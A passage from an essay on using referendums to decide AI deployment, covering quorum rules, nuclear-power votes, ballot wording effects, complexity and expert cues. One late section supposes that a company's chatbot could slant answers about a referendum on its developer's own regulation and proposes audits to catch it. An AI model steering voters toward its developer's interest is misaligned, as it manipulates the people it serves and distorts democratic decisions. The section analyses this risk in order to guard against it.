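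Expertise makes regulators and companies much better at estimating the size of a risk than at judging whether it is acceptable. A regulator's right to decide what is acceptable has to come from the law. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the AI Office reviews a value judgment that neither voters nor legislators have made.

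## Who turns out, and can a turnout rule decide the result?

An equal vote treats people as equals even if they don't use it. But if only one in five people votes on whether to release an AI model, it is hard to call the result the public's decision. Many referendums attract few voters. *The World of Referendums* (Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 national referendums in nine countries and one territory in 2025. Turnout ranged from 13 percent in the Marshall Islands to an official 88 percent in Guinea, where a military government was seeking approval for a new constitution. Its opponents dispute the figure, so high turnout isn't always a good sign. Turnout was 80 percent in Ecuador and 73 percent in the Cayman Islands. It was about 41 percent in Slovenia's vote on assisted dying, which is normal there, and under 30 percent in Taiwan's vote on restarting a nuclear reactor.

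Many countries set a quorum to prevent a small minority from deciding for everyone. Under a turnout quorum, the result counts only if a set share of the electorate votes. Under an approval quorum, a proposal passes only if a set share of the whole electorate votes yes. The two rules give a proposal's opponents different reasons to vote.

### How opponents can win by staying at home

Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019), in *What are the best quorum rules?*, explain the difference with an electorate of nine people. Suppose a proposal needs a majority, and at least four people must vote. Two supporters and one opponent are going to vote, and another opponent is deciding whether to vote. If she stays home, only three people vote and the proposal fails. If she votes against it, turnout reaches four and the vote is tied, so a coin flip decides and the proposal's chance of passing rises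 from zero to 50 percent.

Now suppose the proposal needs three yes votes instead. Its two supporters are one short whether or not she votes no. If there were three, her no vote would count against theirs. Under an approval quorum like this, a no vote may be unnecessary, but it can't help the proposal pass.

The same thing can happen in a whole country. The Council of Europe's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) gives an example in which 48 percent of the electorate supports a proposal, 5 percent opposes it and 47 percent plans to abstain. If the law requires 50 percent turnout, the 5 percent can defeat the proposal by staying home. They can also skip the campaign, which makes other people more likely to lose interest.

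Aguiar-Conraria and his coauthors tested these incentives on 216 students in Heidelberg, who voted in groups of nine over 48 rounds. In each round, a computer assigned each student to a side, and the student stated the most they would pay to vote. The computer then drew a random cost, and the student voted if the cost was no higher than that amount. Students earned money if their side won. They also earned a little for voting, to imitate a sense of civic duty. When they expected a narrow majority for change, supporters of the status quo voted about 46 percent of the time without a quorum, 43 percent with an approval quorum and only 25 percent with a turnout quorum.

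The turnout quorum also made the minority more likely to win. When six of the nine students favored change, the quorum raised the status quo's chance of winning from 11 to 22 percent. When six favored the status quo, the quorum lowered its chance from 89 to 84 percent, because its supporters abstained more while the other side voted more. The approval quorum raised the status quo's chance by about four points in every case. The groups and payments in these games were small, but an earlier study of real referendums in EU countries from 1970 to 2007 also found that turnout quorums increased abstention and approval quorums did not.

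In *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, Herrera and Mattozzi model how a turnout quorum can discourage so many people from voting that expected turnout exceeds the quorum only when there is no such rule. They call this the "quorum paradox".

Economists disagree about how much better approval quorums are than turnout quorums. Maniquet and Morelli (2015), in *Approval Quorums Dominate Participation Quorums*, find that approval quorums avoid the drawbacks of turnout quorums, but their model assumes that voting takes no effort. Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023), in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*, assume that voting takes some effort, so opponents who expect the yes side to fall short of the quorum may stay at home under either rule. If they all do, every vote is a yes vote, and requiring a million votes is the same as requiring a million yes votes. Vorobyev and his coauthors still conclude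 that an approval quorum, or no quorum at all, is often best for voters.

The Council of Europe advises against both turnout and approval quorums in principle, and accepts approval quorums only for fundamental constitutional questions, partly because a high one makes change nearly impossible. In Taiwan, 5.65 million people voted to lower the voting age to 18 and 5.02 million voted against (Taipei Times, 2022). The amendment failed because it needed yes votes from half of the electorate, or about 9.62 million people. At that turnout, even 90 percent support would not have been enough.

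### Quorums in votes on nuclear power

In October 2008, Lithuanians voted on whether to keep the Ignalina nuclear plant running until a new one was ready. The plant's design resembled Chernobyl's, and Lithuania had promised to close it when it joined the European Union. Of the valid votes, 91.4 percent were in favor. But the law required more than half of registered voters to take part, and turnout was 48.43 percent, so the result was void.

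Turnout fell only 42,221 voters short. If that many more opponents had voted no, the proposal would have passed with about 88 percent in favor. Two of six earlier referendums in Lithuania had also missed a 50 percent threshold, according to *Referendums in Europe*, a 2005 study by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's constitutional advisory body. The government closed the plant in 2009, and might have had to even if the proposal had passed, since Lithuanian voters could not change the EU treaty on their own.

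In 2012, Lithuania's parliament called an advisory referendum on building a new nuclear plant. Turnout was 52.58 percent, and 64.77 percent voted no. Former president Valdas Adamkus had called the referendum "nonsense" because the government might go ahead even if the public said no. Lithuania did not build the plant.

The winning side had more support in the void 2008 referendum than in the valid 2012 one. About 43 percent of all registered voters voted to keep the old plant open in 2008, while only 33 percent voted against the new one in 2012. Turnout was about four percentage points higher in 2012.

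Bulgaria voted in January 2013 on whether to build a new nuclear plant, which most people understood to mean restarting the abandoned Belene project. The yes side won 61.49 percent, but turnout was only 20.21 percent. For the result to be binding, the law required turnout to match the previous parliamentary election, which was about 60 percent, not the 50 percent that Vorobyev and colleagues list. Parliament still had to consider the proposal because more than 20 percent had voted, and the next month it voted to abandon Belene. The government had already scrapped the project in March 2012 because of its cost, so the referendum changed little.

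On August 23, 2025, Taiwan held a referendum on whether the Maanshan nuclear plant, whose last reactor had shut down in May, should continue operating if the authorities confirmed that it was safe. The vote was 74.17 percent in favor, with 4,341,432 yes votes and 1,511,693 no votes, on a turnout of 29.53 percent. Under the *Referendum Act* (2018), yes votes must outnumber no votes and also reach a quarter of the electorate, which was 5,000,523 votes. The proposal fell 659,091 short. With the same split, a turnout of about 34 percent would have been enough for it to pass.

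The no votes did not affect this result, so opponents gained nothing by staying at home. They would have gained under Taiwan's earlier rule, which International IDEA's *Quorum requirements for a referendum to be valid* records as requiring half of eligible voters to take part. The first six national referendums all won a majority of yes votes but failed because of low turnout. When the legislature replaced the rule in December 2017, it rejected the Kuomintang party's proposal for an approval quorum of 20 percent and chose 25 percent instead, according to Taipei Times (2017). The Kuomintang was later one of the two parties behind the Maanshan referendum, in which 21.7 percent of the electorate voted yes, enough to meet the quorum it had proposed.

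It seems unlikely that a silent majority opposed the restart. In an early August poll that used the ballot wording, 66 percent agreed with the proposal and 22 percent disagreed. Among those with an opinion, 75 percent agreed, almost the same share as in the referendum. Opposition was stronger in Pingtung County, where the plant is, but even there 57 percent of valid votes were yes.

The failed referendum also didn't ban a restart, only another vote on the same question for two years. President Lai Ching-te had advised people to vote no, but afterward acknowledged that the public wanted "diversified energy options" and said he would consider safer nuclear power that produced less waste. The nuclear regulator had already proposed rules under which an operator could apply to renew a reactor's license. The government could therefore still pursue a restart on its own, even though the quorum had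 kept voters from ordering one.

### Do voters differ from non-voters?

When many people stay at home, it is unclear whether they oppose the proposal or just don't care, as the political scientist Robin Gut points out in Swissinfo's *What it takes for a referendum to be fair*. Switzerland has unusually good evidence on this because, until 1999, researchers asked non-voters after each national referendum how they would have voted.

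Leininger and Heyne (2017), in *How representative are referendums?*, used these surveys to study 148 referendums held between 1981 and 1999, when turnout averaged 41 percent. They gave more weight to non-voters because non-voters were less likely to answer the surveys and sometimes claimed to have voted. They then compared the official yes share with the estimated yes share in the whole population.

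The average gap was about 6 percentage points. Much of this may be survey error, because the surveys' estimates of how voters had voted were off by 4.8 points on average. The gap was largest when turnout was low. In the simplest version of the study's model, it is about 8 points at 30 percent turnout and 5 points at 50 percent. It was also larger in the early 1980s than in the late 1990s, perhaps because Swiss women, who gained the national vote only in 1971, were still less likely than men to vote. The subject of the referendum made no statistically significant difference, although the study had no separate category for technology.

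The gap rarely changed which side won. The result went against the majority of the population in about 11 of the 148 referendums, and against the majority of non-voters in 22. Leininger and Heyne also compared the results with parliament's decisions. Voters overruled parliament with the population on their side in about 27 cases, and with the population on parliament's side in only about four.

These figures may be too reassuring. The survey gave non-voters only the title of each proposal, and many had probably never thought about the issue. Leininger and Heyne excluded people without an opinion, who made up almost a quarter of respondents on average. People might also choose differently if they had to vote. Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid, whose work they cite, found that support for left-wing positions rose by 20 points in the canton of Vaud after the canton made voting compulsory in 1925.

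For any referendum, we can calculate how much non-voters would have to differ from voters to reverse the result. Suppose a share t of the electorate casts a valid vote, a share v of those voters choose yes, and a share n of everyone else would have voted yes. Support for yes in the whole electorate is then t·v + (1 − t)·n. The last column of the table shows how many non-voters would have had to disagree with the winning side to reduce its support to one half.

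| Referendum | Turnout | Result among voters | Winning side's share of the electorate | Non-voters who would have had to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania 2008 | 48% | 91% yes | 43% | 87% |
| Lithuania 2012 | 53% | 65% no | 33% | 65% |
| Taiwan 2025 | 30% | 74% yes | 22% | 60% |
| Bulgaria 2013 | 20% | 61% yes | 12% | 53% |

The Bulgarian result is weak evidence of what Bulgarians wanted, since a slight majority of non-voters on the other side would have reversed it. The Lithuanian result of 2008 is much stronger evidence, even though the law treated both results as invalid.

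### Low turnout in a vote on AI

If 30 percent of the electorate votes on a deployment threshold for AI models and 75 percent of those voters approve it, most of the public probably does too, especially if polls agree, as they did in Taiwan. If only 55 percent approve it, the result could easily depend on who voted, because the winning side is only 5 points above half and a typical Swiss gap at that turnout is 8 points.

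This reasoning fails if opponents boycott the vote. The yes share then reveals very little about public opinion, because people who would have voted no have chosen not to vote. A turnout quorum encourages boycotts, so a country that adopts one to make the result representative may get a less representative group of voters. A quorum would also make campaigning easier for an AI company that opposed a deployment limit, since it could keep quiet and hope people forgot about the vote. Governments can encourage boycotts too, as Italy's did in 2025 when it asked citizens not to take part in five referendums.

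Even without a boycott, a single vote on AI might be less representative than a typical Swiss one. More than four-fifths of Swiss citizens vote in at least some referendums, so many who miss one vote in another. A rare vote on AI could attract mainly people with strong opinions or a lot of money at stake. Some of the research that Leininger and Heyne review suggests that low turnout skews the electorate by age more than by class. That would be a particular problem for a decision about long-term risk, because young people will live with the consequences longest.

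Quorums protect the status quo, which in the United States allows companies to release AI models without a permit. With a 25 percent approval quorum and 30 percent turnout, a proposal to restrict releases would need about 83 percent of the vote. If the law instead banned models above a threshold until voters approved them, the same quorum would make it equally hard to permit a release, so whoever drafts the law decides which side benefits from low turnout.

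An approval quorum is easiest to defend for a vote to publish a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can reverse the decision. There is less reason to require one for a temporary limit on deployment, which voters or legislators could lift. If voters had to wait two years to vote again, as in Taiwan, developers could release several generations of models in the meantime.

Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues also tested a rejection quorum, which blocks a proposal if enough of the electorate votes no, even if more people vote yes. Opponents therefore have to turn up to use it. In their experiment, four no votes out of nine were enough. When five students favored change, the quorum raised the status quo's chance of winning from 34 to 52 percent. Such a rule could protect a large minority that feared a catastrophe, but it would also let that minority deny everyone else a useful model.

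A simpler way to raise turnout is to hold the referendum on the same day as an election. Turnout in Taiwan's referendum on the voting age, held alongside local elections, was almost twice that of the Maanshan referendum, held alongside only recall votes against several legislators. But many of the extra voters come to choose a government and may have given little thought to AI, so the wording of the question and the campaign could influence them more.

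## How much do the question and the campaign change the result?

In March 1980, Swedes voted on the future of nuclear power, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island had alarmed many of them. All three options on the ballot promised to phase nuclear power out, so people who wanted to keep it permanently had no option to vote for. Parliament decides the wording of Swedish referendums, and the parties had shaped the options to suit themselves.

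| Option | Main backers | What it promised | Share of ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Moderates (conservatives) | Use up to 12 reactors, then phase them out, with no end date | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | Social Democrats and People's Party (liberals) | The same, plus energy saving and public ownership of major power plants | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Centre Party and communists | Close the six working reactors within ten years and never start the others | 38.7% |

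The other 3.3 percent of ballots were blank or invalid. Turnout was 75.6 percent. The figure of 73 percent that sometimes appears leaves out the blank ballots.

Sweden then had six reactors in operation, four complete but not yet running, and two under construction. Lines 1 and 2 therefore let the country double its operating reactors before phasing them out. The fronts of the two ballots were almost identical. The back of the Line 2 ballot had a longer program, which included state and municipal ownership of nuclear plants and a tax on excessive profits from hydropower. The Moderates could not accept public ownership, so they put forward Line 1 without it.

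No option won a majority, and each side could claim to have won. Nearly 97 percent of voters chose some kind of phase-out, but 58 percent chose to use all 12 reactors first. Line 2 beat Line 3, the fast phase-out, by less than half a percentage point. If one in 150 of Line 2's voters had switched, Line 3 would have come first, even though most voters would still have chosen a slower phase-out. The Swedish government describes Lines 1 and 2 as a yes to nuclear power and Line 3 as a no.

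The referendum was advisory, but every party in parliament had promised to follow the result. Parliament decided that the result meant closing each reactor at the end of its working life. It expected the last two to reach that point in 2010, a date that had not appeared on any ballot.

Sweden went on to run all 12 reactors. In 1997, the Social Democratic government and two other parties agreed to drop the 2010 deadline but close both reactors at Barsebäck, which shut in 1999 and 2005. In June 2010, with ten reactors still running, parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. The owners closed four more by the end of 2020, largely because they were losing money. Parliament removed the ten-reactor limit in 2023 and approved state loans and price guarantees for new reactors in 2025. The outcome is closest to Line 1, the least popular option, although even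 Line 1 promised a phase-out.

A government could word an AI referendum the same way, offering release with the company's own safeguards, release with government safeguards, or a ten-year delay. It could then count votes for the first two options as support for release, even if some of those voters only wanted the strictest safeguards they thought could win. Taiwan's 2025 question on the Maanshan nuclear plant left less room for this because it proposed one action on one condition.

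### Different words for the same law

Even a simple yes-or-no question can produce different results depending on how officials describe it. The political scientists Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan tested this in the summer of 2010 by asking about 6,100 Americans to vote on two imaginary measures, one banning same-sex marriage and the other allowing public funding of abortion. They randomly varied the description of each measure and showed some participants endorsements from well-known interest groups.

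The descriptions changed support enough to affect an election's outcome, even though many people already have firm views on both subjects. The effect was much smaller among participants who saw the endorsements. In a smaller experiment in 2012, Burnett and Kogan put a link to the full text of the measure directly below the description, and only 6 percent of participants clicked it.

*State ballot questions and the power of wording*, from The Journalist's Resource, summarizes an experiment by Jeff Hastings and Damon Cann in which 828 people voted on a ban on same-sex marriage. About 39 percent supported the ban when its title was "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", and slightly more than 50 percent did when it was "Protect Marriage". Most of the difference came from people deciding whether to abstain, and few switched sides. The title hardly affected people with a college education.

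The largest effect comes from a real measure, California's Proposition 58 of 2016. In 1998, Californians had passed Proposition 227, which required schools to place most English learners in English-only classes after one year. Proposition 58 repealed that requirement, but its official label did not mention the repeal and began with the words "preserves requirement that public schools ensure students obtain English language proficiency".

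Citrin and DiCamillo (2016), in *Strong Support for Prop. 58*, randomly divided 1,426 likely voters into three groups. Among those who read the official label, 69 percent supported the measure and 14 percent opposed it. The second group read a description that mentioned the repeal and the option for students to take some classes in their native language throughout high school. In that group, 30 percent supported the measure and 51 percent opposed it. The third group read the same description followed by an argument for each side, and 39 percent supported the measure while 41 percent opposed it.

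Neither description was neutral. The official label left out the main legal change, while the alternative stressed one of its least popular possible consequences. Giving people brief arguments from both sides closed less than a quarter of the 39-point gap in support between the two descriptions.

Proposition 58 passed with 74 percent of the vote. In *Politics and the English Language in California*, Citrin, Levy and Wong calculate that California's changing population, the explanation newspapers gave, accounts for little of this result. If each ethnic group had kept its 1998 opinions, the larger share of Latino and Asian voters in 2016 would have raised opposition to Proposition 227 only from 39 to 43 percent. In two of their surveys, no more than 22 percent of voters wanted schools to offer classes in students' native languages all the way through high school. Many people seem to have voted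 for English proficiency without realizing that they were bringing back bilingual education.

The same trick would work on an AI law. Suppose a state requires a license to deploy the most capable models, and a ballot measure would abolish the license but keep a duty to publish safety reports. An official could title the measure "AI Safety and Transparency" and begin the summary with "Preserves requirement that developers publish safety information." The wording would be accurate, but many supporters of licensing would vote to end it.

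### Does wording matter in a real campaign?

People who take a survey usually see a measure for the first time, while voters may have heard about it for months. An error in 2010 let researchers study wording in an actual election. Courts had ordered changes to the ballot language of two California propositions, but Fresno County didn't make them, so its residents saw different wording from voters in the rest of the state.

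Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015), in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*, found that wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, a little-noticed measure about state and local tax revenue. They found no statistically significant effect on Proposition 23, which would have overturned the state's global-warming law. Both sides campaigned hard on that measure. Wording may still have affected the vote on Proposition 23, and the comparison covers only one county. But the result is consistent with Burnett and Kogan's finding that wording matters less to people who have other information.

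Campaigns also inform voters. *Voter Competency, Information, and Campaign Effects in Representative and Direct Democracy* (Burnett, 2010) reports that in 2008 surveys in San Diego, voters knew more about a proposition with active campaigns on both sides than about one its sponsors had abandoned. Voters also used endorsements less often than political scientists had assumed, and Burnett recommended printing endorsements on the ballot.

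Proposition 58 had a one-sided campaign. Its supporters raised about $5.7 million and its opponents raised nothing, so few people had a reason to tell voters what the label left out. The wording of an AI measure is likely to matter most in a similar case, such as a technical amendment to a compute threshold low on a long ballot. A vote on whether to release a famous model would attract far more attention.

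Whoever writes the description still has an advantage in a close vote. In California that is the attorney general, an elected politician. *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* (Lucas, 2026) describes a dispute over Proposition 39, a voter identification measure. Attorney General Rob Bonta replaced a summary that began "Establishes additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements" with one that began "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification." A judge sided with him in August, and the measure's supporters appealed.

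Lucas writes for a conservative outlet and mostly blames Democrats, but he also reports that a Republican official in Missouri approved a misleading description. It did not tell voters that the measure would repeal an abortion-rights amendment they had passed in 2024, and a court of appeals rewrote it. In Massachusetts, the state's highest court removed a proposed tax cut from the 2026 ballot because the attorney general's summary was misleading. Judges can therefore correct the worst descriptions, though the Massachusetts ruling also prevented voters from deciding on the tax cut.

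### Complicated proposals and the status quo

A law on deploying AI models would be hard to describe fairly, partly because it would be complicated. Swiss voters face complicated proposals several times a year, and the government sends every household a booklet explaining them. In *Complex Ballot Propositions, Individual Voting Behavior, and Status quo Bias*, Hessami and Resnjanskij (2018) studied 223 national votes from 1981 to 2010. They measured complexity by the number of words in the booklet's information and debate sections, and combined this with surveys taken after each vote.

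By one estimate, moving a proposal from the simplest tenth to the most complex tenth would reduce its support among voters by 5.6 percentage points. With that much added complexity, another 12 percent of the proposals in the sample would have failed. The effect would have been larger if everyone had voted, because complexity also discourages many people who would have voted no out of caution from voting at all. People who found it hard to form an opinion were 11.5 points less likely to vote and 4.7 points more likely to vote no.

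Hessami and Resnjanskij checked whether a long booklet was a sign of something else, such as a more important proposal, and found that this did not explain their results. They also found the same effect among people who had not read the booklet, which suggests that the proposals themselves were harder to understand.

Complexity can also win votes. In *How do voters react to complex choices in a direct democracy?*, Hessami (2016) counted the separate subjects in each of 153 Swiss proposals and found between one and twelve. Support rose with the number of subjects, then fell. Adding a subject can win over another group of voters, for example by compensating people who would lose from a reform, but at some point the package becomes too hard to judge. An AI bill that combined a deployment threshold with money for retraining workers might gain support this way, but the result would reveal less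 about what voters thought of the threshold.

Hessami attributes the fall in support to voters' mistakes, which can hurt a good proposal even if voters are equally likely to err in either direction. Suppose a law would slightly benefit 60 voters out of 100 and badly hurt the other 40. If a quarter of the 60 mistakenly conclude that it would hurt them, 15 supporters become opponents. Others among the 60 may overestimate the benefit, but they were going to vote yes anyway. The 40 have so much to lose that small errors don't change their minds. The law then fails by 55 votes to 45.

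This argument assumes that the proposal would benefit most people, which Hessami considers plausible for Switzerland. If the proposal would slightly hurt most people and greatly benefit a few, the same kind of mistake would add yes votes. Confusion about an AI proposal could therefore help a bad one pass.

American evidence on complexity is mixed too. Lucas reports that Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, assessed 800 ballot measures and found that those with more complex language were somewhat more likely to pass. This comparison is weaker than the Swiss one because it covers only the text's readability, and measures written in legal language may differ in other ways, such as being less controversial.

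### Two ballot questions about one AI model

People often prefer to leave things as they are, particularly when they are unsure. In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues randomly assigned people different wordings of ballot measures on five policies that affect the rights of minorities. Presenting one side or the other as the status quo changed support by 5 to 8 percentage points, with the largest effect on the least informed.

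Now imagine that a company wants to publish the weights of a powerful new model, and a government asks voters one of these questions:

- Should the law prohibit the company from publishing the weights of its new model?
- Should the law permit the company to publish the weights of its new model?

Under the first question, the company may publish the model unless voters say yes, while under the second it may publish only if they say yes. Suppose the public is evenly divided, but support for publishing is 6 points higher when publishing is the status quo. About 53 percent would then vote no to either question, so the company could publish under the first but not under the second.

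Real votes may not follow this pattern as closely. Robinson and Warshaw (2023), in *AAPOR 2022 Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments*, tested wording on expanding Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), parental consent for abortion, background checks for gun buyers, and marijuana. They concluded that status quo bias probably explains only some of the gap between opinion polls and election results, and that the effect does not always go in the expected direction.

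Researchers also disagree about why proposals lose support. *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (2021) argues that uninformed voters do not automatically choose no, and that opponents benefit because negative arguments are more persuasive than positive ones. If so, a no campaign could effectively warn about lost medical discoveries on the first question and about biological weapons on the second, but its advantage would shrink if voters never heard those warnings. The easy victory of Proposition 58, which had almost no organized opposition, fits this explanation.

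*All or Nothing* reports an experiment on three real measures from 2022, each with several provisions. Negativity mattered most on the most complex and least polarized issue. AI deployment could well be both complex and unpolarized. Many voters would have no party loyalty to guide them, and a single unpopular clause might lead them to reject a law they mostly supported.

A government could reduce the bias by asking voters to choose between "permit publication" and "prohibit publication", with each option listed first on half the ballots. It should also explain what is legal now and what each choice would change. These changes would make it harder to win through wording alone, but they would not remove the default, because the law still has to apply to models nobody has voted on.

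### California's vote on labeling genetically modified food

On November 6, 2012, Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on many foods made from genetically modified plants or animals. It would also have stopped companies from marketing such food as "natural". The measure exempted restaurant meals, alcohol and meat from animals that had eaten genetically modified feed.

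In September, a poll for the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61 percent in favor and 25 percent against. By late October the same pollsters found 44 percent in favor and 42 percent against. The measure lost with 48.6 percent of the vote.

Opponents spent about $46 million and supporters about $9 million. Monsanto and DuPont, which sold genetically modified seeds, were among the largest donors to the no campaign, along with big food manufacturers. The campaign argued that this particular law would raise grocery bills, encourage lawsuits and exempt too many foods, so it did not need to persuade Californians that they had no right to know what they ate.

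The companies' spending was not necessarily decisive. Many newspapers also opposed the measure, and some people who liked the idea of labels may have had good reasons to dislike the exemptions. Initiatives also often lose support as voters hear arguments against them, and the bigger spender can lose. Opponents of Proposition 227 spent $3.3 million in 1998 against its supporters' $1.2 million, but it passed with 61 percent of the vote.

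Still, the companies that Proposition 37 would have regulated had five times as much to spend as its supporters, and a 36-point lead disappeared in about two months. This is a reason to be cautious about the Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence. A well-funded campaign could tell the people polled that a specific ban might deprive them of a cure or a job, or let China get ahead.

### When the subject of the vote can talk to voters

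Monsanto could pay for television advertisements, but AI companies also own assistants that voters already use to answer their questions. Experiments from 2025 suggest that these assistants can be persuasive.

In a study published in Nature in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk with AI models before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They told each model to argue for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, more than political videos typically do. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

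The same researchers tested a Massachusetts ballot measure that would have legalized some psychedelic drugs, and again found large effects on support. This vote is closer to an AI referendum than a presidential election is, because people often know less about a ballot measure than about a candidate and have no long-standing loyalty to it.

The models persuaded people mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of which were wrong. In Science the same week, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues described a larger set of experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and more than 700 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to about half, and instructing it to use more information also made it more persuasive. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Roughly two-fifths of the effect remained a month after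 the conversation, so a company would gain most from conversations shortly before the vote.

These results probably overstate what would happen in a campaign. The researchers recruited people to discuss politics with a chatbot, while many voters would never do so or would stop when they noticed it was taking sides. A shift of a few points on an attitude scale also doesn't necessarily mean a shift of a few points in an election, and the other side could use chatbots too. But the companies have released more capable models since then.

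A small effect could change the result of a close vote. Suppose 51 percent of voters support a limit on deployment, and 30 percent of voters ask a chatbot about it. If the conversations persuade one in twenty of those who ask to switch from yes to no, support falls to 49.5 percent. A widely used chatbot would also give voters the kind of shared cue that weakens Condorcet's jury theorem.

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) thinks AI could change the whole process of a popular initiative. A group could use it to draft a law, find likely signatories, and then give every voter a different argument. Altman fears that voters would no longer take part in a common debate. His main example is an imaginary campaign in 2029. Some of his real examples are weak, because the 2016 Brexit vote and Chile's 2022 constitutional referendum both took place before ChatGPT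 existed.

He also proposes safeguards, including visible labels on AI-generated political content, independent audits of algorithms, penalties for fake grassroots campaigns, and a period for public debate after an initiative qualifies and before the vote. Labels would do little about the conflict of interest in an AI referendum. People who ask ChatGPT whether to support a limit on OpenAI's models already know they are talking to an AI system, but not whether OpenAI has trained or instructed it to favor one answer.

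The company's model could influence voters without lying. It could mention the medical benefits of a release first and the risks last, or describe a proposed threshold as "untested" and the current rules as "flexible". It might do this even if nobody intended it, because the company trained it on its own view of AI safety. A company that wants regulation, perhaps because the rules would burden smaller competitors, could use its model to influence voters in the other direction.

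A government could require chatbots to refuse questions about the referendum. That would remove a possible source of bias, but also help for voters who cannot make sense of 10²⁶ operations and do not have time to read the law. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions while using them to strengthen public debate. Explaining a ballot measure is acceptable by that standard, but it is hard to defend leaving the explanation to a company with billions of dollars at stake.

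A better rule would let chatbots answer and have independent auditors test them throughout the campaign. The auditors could ask each major model the same few hundred questions, in the words ordinary voters use, and publish the answers. They could also check whether a model answers differently about a measure that would restrict its developer than about a similar measure on medicines or aircraft. They would need access to the versions the public uses, including any hidden instructions, because a company could otherwise give auditors more balanced answers than it gives voters.

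## Do voters follow experts on technical questions?

Voters who don't have time to study a law on AI models can vote the same way as someone who has studied it. Switzerland has an unusually long record of how often voters do this, because its parliament recommends a yes or a no before each national referendum. Stadelmann and Torgler (2013), in *Bounded Rationality and Voting Decisions over 160 Years*, compared these recommendations with the results of 555 votes between 1848 and 2009.

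Stadelmann and Torgler expected voters to rely on parliament more when a decision was harder. They measured difficulty by the number of questions on the ballot that day, since more questions leave people less attention for each, and by turnout. Swiss voters can leave some questions blank, so if a question drew fewer votes in a canton than another on the same day, the researchers assumed that people there had followed it less closely.

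The simplest comparison is in an earlier version of the study, Stadelmann and Torgler's *Bounded Rationality and Voting Decisions* (2012). It gives the share of cantonal results that were a yes:

| | Parliament recommended no | Parliament recommended yes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote that day | 17.8% | 60.4% | 42.7 points |
| Several votes that day | 12.3% | 65.4% | 53.1 points |

The gap was about 10 points wider on days with several votes. A statistical model in the 2013 version gives a similar result, with the effect of a yes recommendation increasing by about 9 points when the number of votes a day went from one to three. The effect was also 5.6 to 7.2 points larger for questions with lower turnout.

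Much of the gap on single-vote days may have nothing to do with persuasion. As Stadelmann and Torgler point out, parliament could be recommending a yes on sensible proposals that voters would have accepted anyway. The extra 10 points are better evidence that busy voters follow parliament. But they measure how cantons voted, and a few people changing their minds can move an evenly split canton from no to yes, so the share of voters who changed sides may be much smaller. In one version of the analysis, the effect also shrinks to about 4 points after 1945, which Stadelmann and Torgler think is mostly because single-vote days had become rare.

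Parliament's recommendation is a political cue rather than a scientific one. Its members may listen to scientists, but they also bargain with other parties and answer to voters and lobbyists. Stadelmann and Torgler called parliament "the expert specialist" in the 2012 version of their study and "trusted representatives" in the published one, which is more accurate. They also looked at recommendations from seven business, union and farmers' groups, and found that voters were no more likely to follow these when the ballot was crowded. None of the seven was a scientific body, so the study doesn't show whether voters facing a crowded ballot would follow one.

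Parliament's influence could either add to voters' caution about a complicated AI proposal or offset it. The Swiss parliament recommends its own laws and usually opposes citizens' initiatives. A complicated initiative to limit AI releases would therefore probably face parliament's opposition as well as voters' caution, whereas parliament's support might help an equally complicated law of its own pass.

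### Stem cells and gene technology

In 2004, Swiss voters in every canton approved a law allowing research on stem cells from human embryos. Stadelmann and Torgler (2017), in *Voting on Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, compared 471 citizens surveyed after the vote with 160 members of the lower house of parliament. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and canton, they found that politicians were about 10 percentage points less likely than citizens to accept the law.

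Citizens who seldom or never went to church were at least 15 percentage points more likely to vote yes than others. Party mattered even more, since Liberal supporters were 57 points more likely to vote yes than Christian Democrat supporters. A university degree made almost no difference.

The voters ended up closer to the researchers than their representatives did, but this doesn't show that they followed the researchers. Biologists could tell them which diseases stem cells might help to treat, but whether it is wrong to destroy an embryo is a moral question. The effect of church attendance suggests that many people were answering that question. In a sense, voters were also following parliament, because a majority of its members had backed the law.

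Scientists played a much larger part in the campaign over the 1998 gene-protection initiative. Environmental, animal-protection and farming groups wanted to ban genetically modified animals, the release of any modified organism into the environment, and patents on modified animals and plants. In early 1996, more than 70 percent of people with an opinion told pollsters they rejected gene technology.

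According to Menzi's *Gen-Schutz-Initianten verlieren einen Abstimmungskampf der Superlative* (2010), the campaign was the most expensive in Swiss history up to that time. Drug companies paid for posters of sick children whom the technology might help. Four of the country's five Nobel laureates spoke out against the ban, and The Independent reported that some 5,000 scientists demonstrated for freedom of research. The government and parliament also opposed the ban. On June 7, 1998, 66.7 percent voted no on a turnout of 41.3 percent, and the initiative lost in every canton.

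The scientists won, but they didn't convince most people that the technology was safe. *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 7. Juni 1998* (Hardmeier and Scheiwiller 1998) describes the official survey after the vote. In it, 58 percent agreed that releasing modified organisms carried unforeseeable and uncontrollable risks, but 44 percent of the voters who agreed still voted against the ban. Of the 57 percent of voters who opposed using gene technology on animals, almost half also voted against the ban.

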